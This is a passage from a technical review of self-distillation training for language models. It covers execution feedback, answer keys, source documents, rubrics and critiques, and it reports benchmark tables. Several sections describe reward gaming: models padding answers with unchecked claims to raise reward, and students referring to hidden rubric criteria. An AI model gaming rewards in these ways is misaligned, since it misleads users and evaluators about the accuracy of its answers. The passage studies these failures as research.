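Such a vote could still catch some invented details, such as the three different wrong birthdays that Kalai and colleagues got from one model. But a widespread misconception would get the most votes, and so would an invented date that the model happened to repeat.

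## What kinds of outside information correct the teacher's errors?

If a model usually answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a vote among its own answers will usually pick Sydney too. Only information from outside the model can show that this answer is wrong, and each kind of outside information reveals some errors but not others.

| Outside information | Errors it can reveal | Errors that stay hidden |
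|---|---|---|
| Program output and tests | Crashes and wrong results on tested inputs | Bugs on other inputs, false comments in the code |
| Answer key | A wrong final answer | False reasoning that ends in the right answer |
| Source documents | Claims that contradict the documents | Claims the documents don't cover, errors in the documents |
| Rubric | Missing content | False claims that no criterion mentions |
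| Written critique | Any error the critic notices, and where it is | Errors the critic overlooks or shares |

Because a biography has no single result to check, developers have to rely on documents, rubrics or critiques to find its errors.

### Error messages from a running program

SDPO, the method of Hübotter and colleagues, gives the teacher the output of the student's own program. The student writes several programs for each problem, and the trainers run them on a set of tests. The teacher's prompt then contains:

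- the problem;
- one of the student's programs that passed the tests, if there is one;
- otherwise, the error output from the student's failed attempt;
- an instruction to solve the original problem correctly.

In one example, the prompt asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the student writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher then favours a range that stops before n, without being given a corrected program. The teacher would also follow the feedback if it were wrong, and Hübotter and colleagues warn that misleading feedback may prevent the model from learning.

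On LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after generating a quarter as many programs. But the model was tested on the same problems it trained on, and Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO lowered accuracy on unseen ones. Training also used only a random half of each problem's tests, so a bug that only one test reveals had a 50% chance of being missed.

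Hübotter and colleagues compared kinds of feedback by training the model for 60 steps with different text in the teacher's prompt. Accuracy reached 39.9% with error output alone, 42.6% with one of the student's passing programs alone, and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's failed program as well lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to repeat that program.

Error messages can also help before the model has solved a problem. In a separate test, the model trained on one very hard problem at a time, so the teacher had no passing program to read until the first success. Over nine such problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the untrained model and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept past feedback in the prompt. A single round of feedback was almost never enough for the untrained model to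 solve a problem, so the correction must have built up over many updates.

Feedback doesn't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors. The model scored 26.3% with execution feedback and 30.4% with only the problem in the teacher's prompt. The three runs with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6%, so the gap is weak evidence that feedback does harm, but the results show no benefit. The paper suggests that error messages may add no new information for a model of this size.

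### Knowing only whether an answer was right

An answer key can show that an answer is wrong without explaining why. In *ReTeach*, Tang, Li and Yu (2026) built a teacher from the model's own attempts and information about which ones were wrong. The teacher never sees the correct answer.

1. The student attempts a problem, and a script checks its final answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, the teacher reads the attempt, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again.
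3. If the second answer is also wrong, the teacher reflects on both failures and makes one last attempt.
4. The failed attempts and the latest reflection become the teacher's context. The student then learns from the teacher's probabilities for its original response.

Qwen3-8B gave these results, averaged over three seeds.

| Benchmark | No training | GRPO | ReTeach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.8% | 62.0% | 64.2% |
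| Materials science | 64.9% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| Tool use | 57.9% | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 76.9% | 76.5% | 78.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.9% | 70.4% | 70.5% |
| HMMT 2025 | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.8% |
| Average | 61.9% | 64.1% | 65.5% |

The average margin over GRPO is 1.4 points, but on two of the six benchmarks it is 0.3 points or less, which is well within the variation between runs. Robert and Qader note that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, but researchers have not seen this effect in Llama or OLMo. The method therefore needs to be tested on another model family.

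The reflections seem to help, since accuracy on physics fell to 62.9% when the teacher retried without writing one. But a successful retry doesn't prove that the reflection was correct. If a question has four options and the student chose a wrong one, a teacher that guesses among the remaining options has a two-in-three chance of finding the right one within two retries. If a guess succeeded, the reflection would enter training as if it had helped.

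A strict checker can also reject answers that are nearly right. In the tool-use task, most of the rejected calls that Tang and colleagues inspected had the correct required arguments and differed only in optional ones. Giving unsolved problems a small weight in the loss improved tool use but did not consistently improve results in mathematics or science.

RLSD and the outcome-guided method of Wang, Luo and colleagues also rely on an answer key. All three methods count a response as correct if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is false.

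### Source documents and rewards for each claim

Developers can put documents in the teacher's prompt or use them to check what the student writes. When Shenfeld and colleagues put articles in the prompt, their student learned most of the facts in them. But when Lin and colleagues put documents in the prompt, their student became less accurate about people its training did not cover. Comparing each claim in the student's own text with evidence can reveal false ones.

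Luo and colleagues tested two rewards of this kind, both published in 2025, by training models with GRPO. The first is

r = S/N + λ log(1 + S) + μR

where N is the number of claims in the response, S is the number that search results support, R is a judge model's score for relevance, and λ and μ are weights. Without the second term, a model could earn the highest factual score with one safe sentence.

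However, the second term also rewards adding claims. If λ is 0.1 and two responses are equally relevant, one with ten claims, all supported, scores 1.24, while one with 21 claims, 20 of them supported, scores 1.26. Training therefore reinforces the longer response more, despite its false claim.

The second reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the response and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. A response with one wrong date gets the same reward as one with thirty false claims, which encourages caution. But an invented detail can pass if no retrieved document mentions the subject.

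Luo and colleagues compared both rewards with the first stage of their method, calibration-aware generation, which teaches a model to leave unreliable reasoning out of its answer. The scores are VeriScore averages over five sets of long-form prompts.

| Model | No training | Reward for supported claims | Reward for no contradictions | Calibration-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
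| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The rewards raised Llama's score by more than six points but did little for the two smaller Qwen models. Luo and colleagues ran these rewards as baselines for their own method, so more careful tuning might give better results.

Claim-level rewards are expensive because the trainers have to check every response the model generates. Zhao, Liu and colleagues give a cost of $0.49 per response for the SAFE checker. At that price, scoring eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts would cost about $20,000, though other checkers may be cheaper.

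Calibration-aware generation uses search results only to prepare the training data. A reasoning step counts as reliable if the share of its claims that search results support reaches a threshold. If a true claim is worth u₁ and a false one costs u₂, the best threshold is

u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

so a model should be at least 75% sure of a claim if a falsehood does three times as much harm as a truth does good. In practice, the researchers chose the threshold by trying several values. In a sample of 1,000 answers, having GPT-5 take out or soften the unreliable material raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%.

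After training, three Qwen models wrote final answers that were 56% to 63% shorter, but their reasoning shrank by only 3% to 13%. Most of the improvement seems to come from leaving claims out. When Qwen3-14B learned to label its reasoning but kept its original answers, it averaged 68.0, compared with 73.1 for the full method. VeriScore gives credit for the number of supported claims only up to a typical level, so an answer can lose true details beyond that level without scoring lower. Training Qwen3-8B to decline questions it was likely to get wrong worked much worse, and its score fell to 30.2.

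Documents helped far more when the model could read them while answering. Qwen3-14B scored 43.5 on biographies before training and 54.7 after calibration-aware training. With retrieved documents in its prompt, the untrained model scored 87.6 and the trained one 89.9. Training on checked claims does not replace access to the evidence. Even with that access, a falsehood that many websites repeat can count as supported.

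### Rubrics without a judge

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. Trainers usually give it to a judge model that scores each response. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the rubric in the prompt of a frozen teacher. The student then learns by ordinary on-policy self-distillation, from one response at a time and without a judge.

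The experiments used four Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The comparison method was GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 16 responses to each prompt. A stronger judge, GPT-5.4, graded the final models.

| Training | Average gain, medicine | Average gain, science |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-guided self-distillation | +6.1 points | +4.9 points |
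| GRPO with a judge | +5.9 points | +4.5 points |

Rezaei and colleagues treat these results as a tie, because most runs used a single seed. Self-distillation's main advantage was its lower cost, since GRPO needed about a million judge calls in medicine and 1.6 million in science.

A better training judge, gpt-oss-120b, changed the comparison in science. With this judge, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 39.2% with GRPO and 35.9% with self-distillation. In medicine, the two methods were almost equal, at 36.7% and 36.8%.

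The students learned only a small part of what the rubric contributes. With the rubric in the prompt, the untrained models scored 43 to 46 points higher on medical questions. The trained students, without a rubric in the prompt, gained an average of 8.8 points on questions from the same collection. A student can learn general habits, such as covering symptoms and treatment, but it has no access to the specific criteria for a new question.

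A rubric describes what an answer should contain, and some criteria include facts. For a question about the disease caused by a long-term lack of vitamin B1, one criterion requires the answer to name beriberi. A response that names beriberi but invents a dose for treating it still meets that criterion.

Rezaei and colleagues therefore measured factual accuracy separately for one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. They used GPT-5.4 to extract the medical claims from Qwen's answers to 300 health questions and to judge whether each claim was true.

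| Training | Claims per answer | False claims per answer | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 | 4.9 | 30.5% |
| Rubric-guided self-distillation | 25.8 | 9.1 | 35.1% |
| GRPO with a judge | 38.4 | 17.3 | 45.1% |

Self-distillation added about ten claims to each answer, and roughly four of them were false. The model met more of the criteria but made nearly twice as many false statements. GRPO did worse, probably because its judge rewarded claims without checking whether they were true.

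This audit is valuable despite its limits because claim-level measurements of on-policy self-distillation on long text are very rare. It covers only one model, and its judge, GPT-5.4, assessed the claims from memory and counted oversimplified statements as false. Still, the result is what one would expect from the information gap between teacher and student, since a teacher given thirty criteria encourages details that the student may not have learned.

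The students could also learn to refer to text they had never seen. When the prompt included a rubric, the thinking passage mentioned the criteria in more than 70% of the Qwen3 models' responses, although the prompt asked for an answer that did not refer to them. One passage included "That covers criterion 1." Rezaei and colleagues left these passages out of the loss, which improved scores by 2 to 4 points.

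### Can a teacher find an error without writing a critique?

A critique can quote the wrong sentence and explain why it is wrong. A teacher with the correct solution in its prompt might also identify that sentence through the probabilities it assigns. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on wrong solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. One model marked the false sentences, and two other models had to agree.

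The results for Qwen3-1.7B cover two effects of the extra text in the teacher's prompt, measured over the 20 tokens after the first false sentence. The first is how much the text changed the teacher's probabilities, compared with the change after earlier, correct sentences. The second is whether it made the student's tokens more or less likely. Both are in standard deviations, after subtracting the effect of similar text about another problem. A useful teacher would have a positive value for the first and a negative value for the second.

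| Text in the teacher's prompt | Puzzles, change after the error | Puzzles, student's tokens | Hardest mathematics, change after the error | Hardest mathematics, student's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 | +0.78 | −0.54 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.07 |

Even with the correct solution in its prompt, the teacher barely lowered the probability of the student's errors. On the hardest mathematics problems, it slightly raised the probability of the student's mistaken text. The teacher's signal, averaged over a whole solution, did not reliably distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem.

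Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error is a reasoning task, because it requires comparing the student's solution with the correct one. A teacher that only computes next-token probabilities never writes out that comparison. When GPT-5.2 wrote critiques, it quoted text within five sentences of a marked error in 57% to 67% of the wrong solutions, compared with 18% to 21% for Qwen3-1.7B. For one puzzle, Qwen3-1.7B listed five "errors", described each as correct, and then copied the reference answer.

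In a small test, the researchers also trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles for 100 steps. The table gives accuracy on puzzles larger than those in training.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| GRPO and a teacher with the correct solution | 56.7% |
| The same, with the student's own critiques | 59.3% |
| The same, with critiques by GPT-5-mini | 60.6% |

The second row shows that a teacher can improve accuracy without reliably locating errors. Critiques added a further gain, even when the student wrote them, and those critiques took up only 6% of the training time. The test covers one kind of puzzle, so the size of the gain may differ on other tasks.

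All the critics had the correct solution in their prompts, including the student when it reviewed its own work. The experiment therefore shows that a critique is a good way to pass on outside information, but not that a model can find its own mistakes without help. If a critic would also name Sydney as Australia's capital, and had no document with the correct answer, it would leave the error in place.
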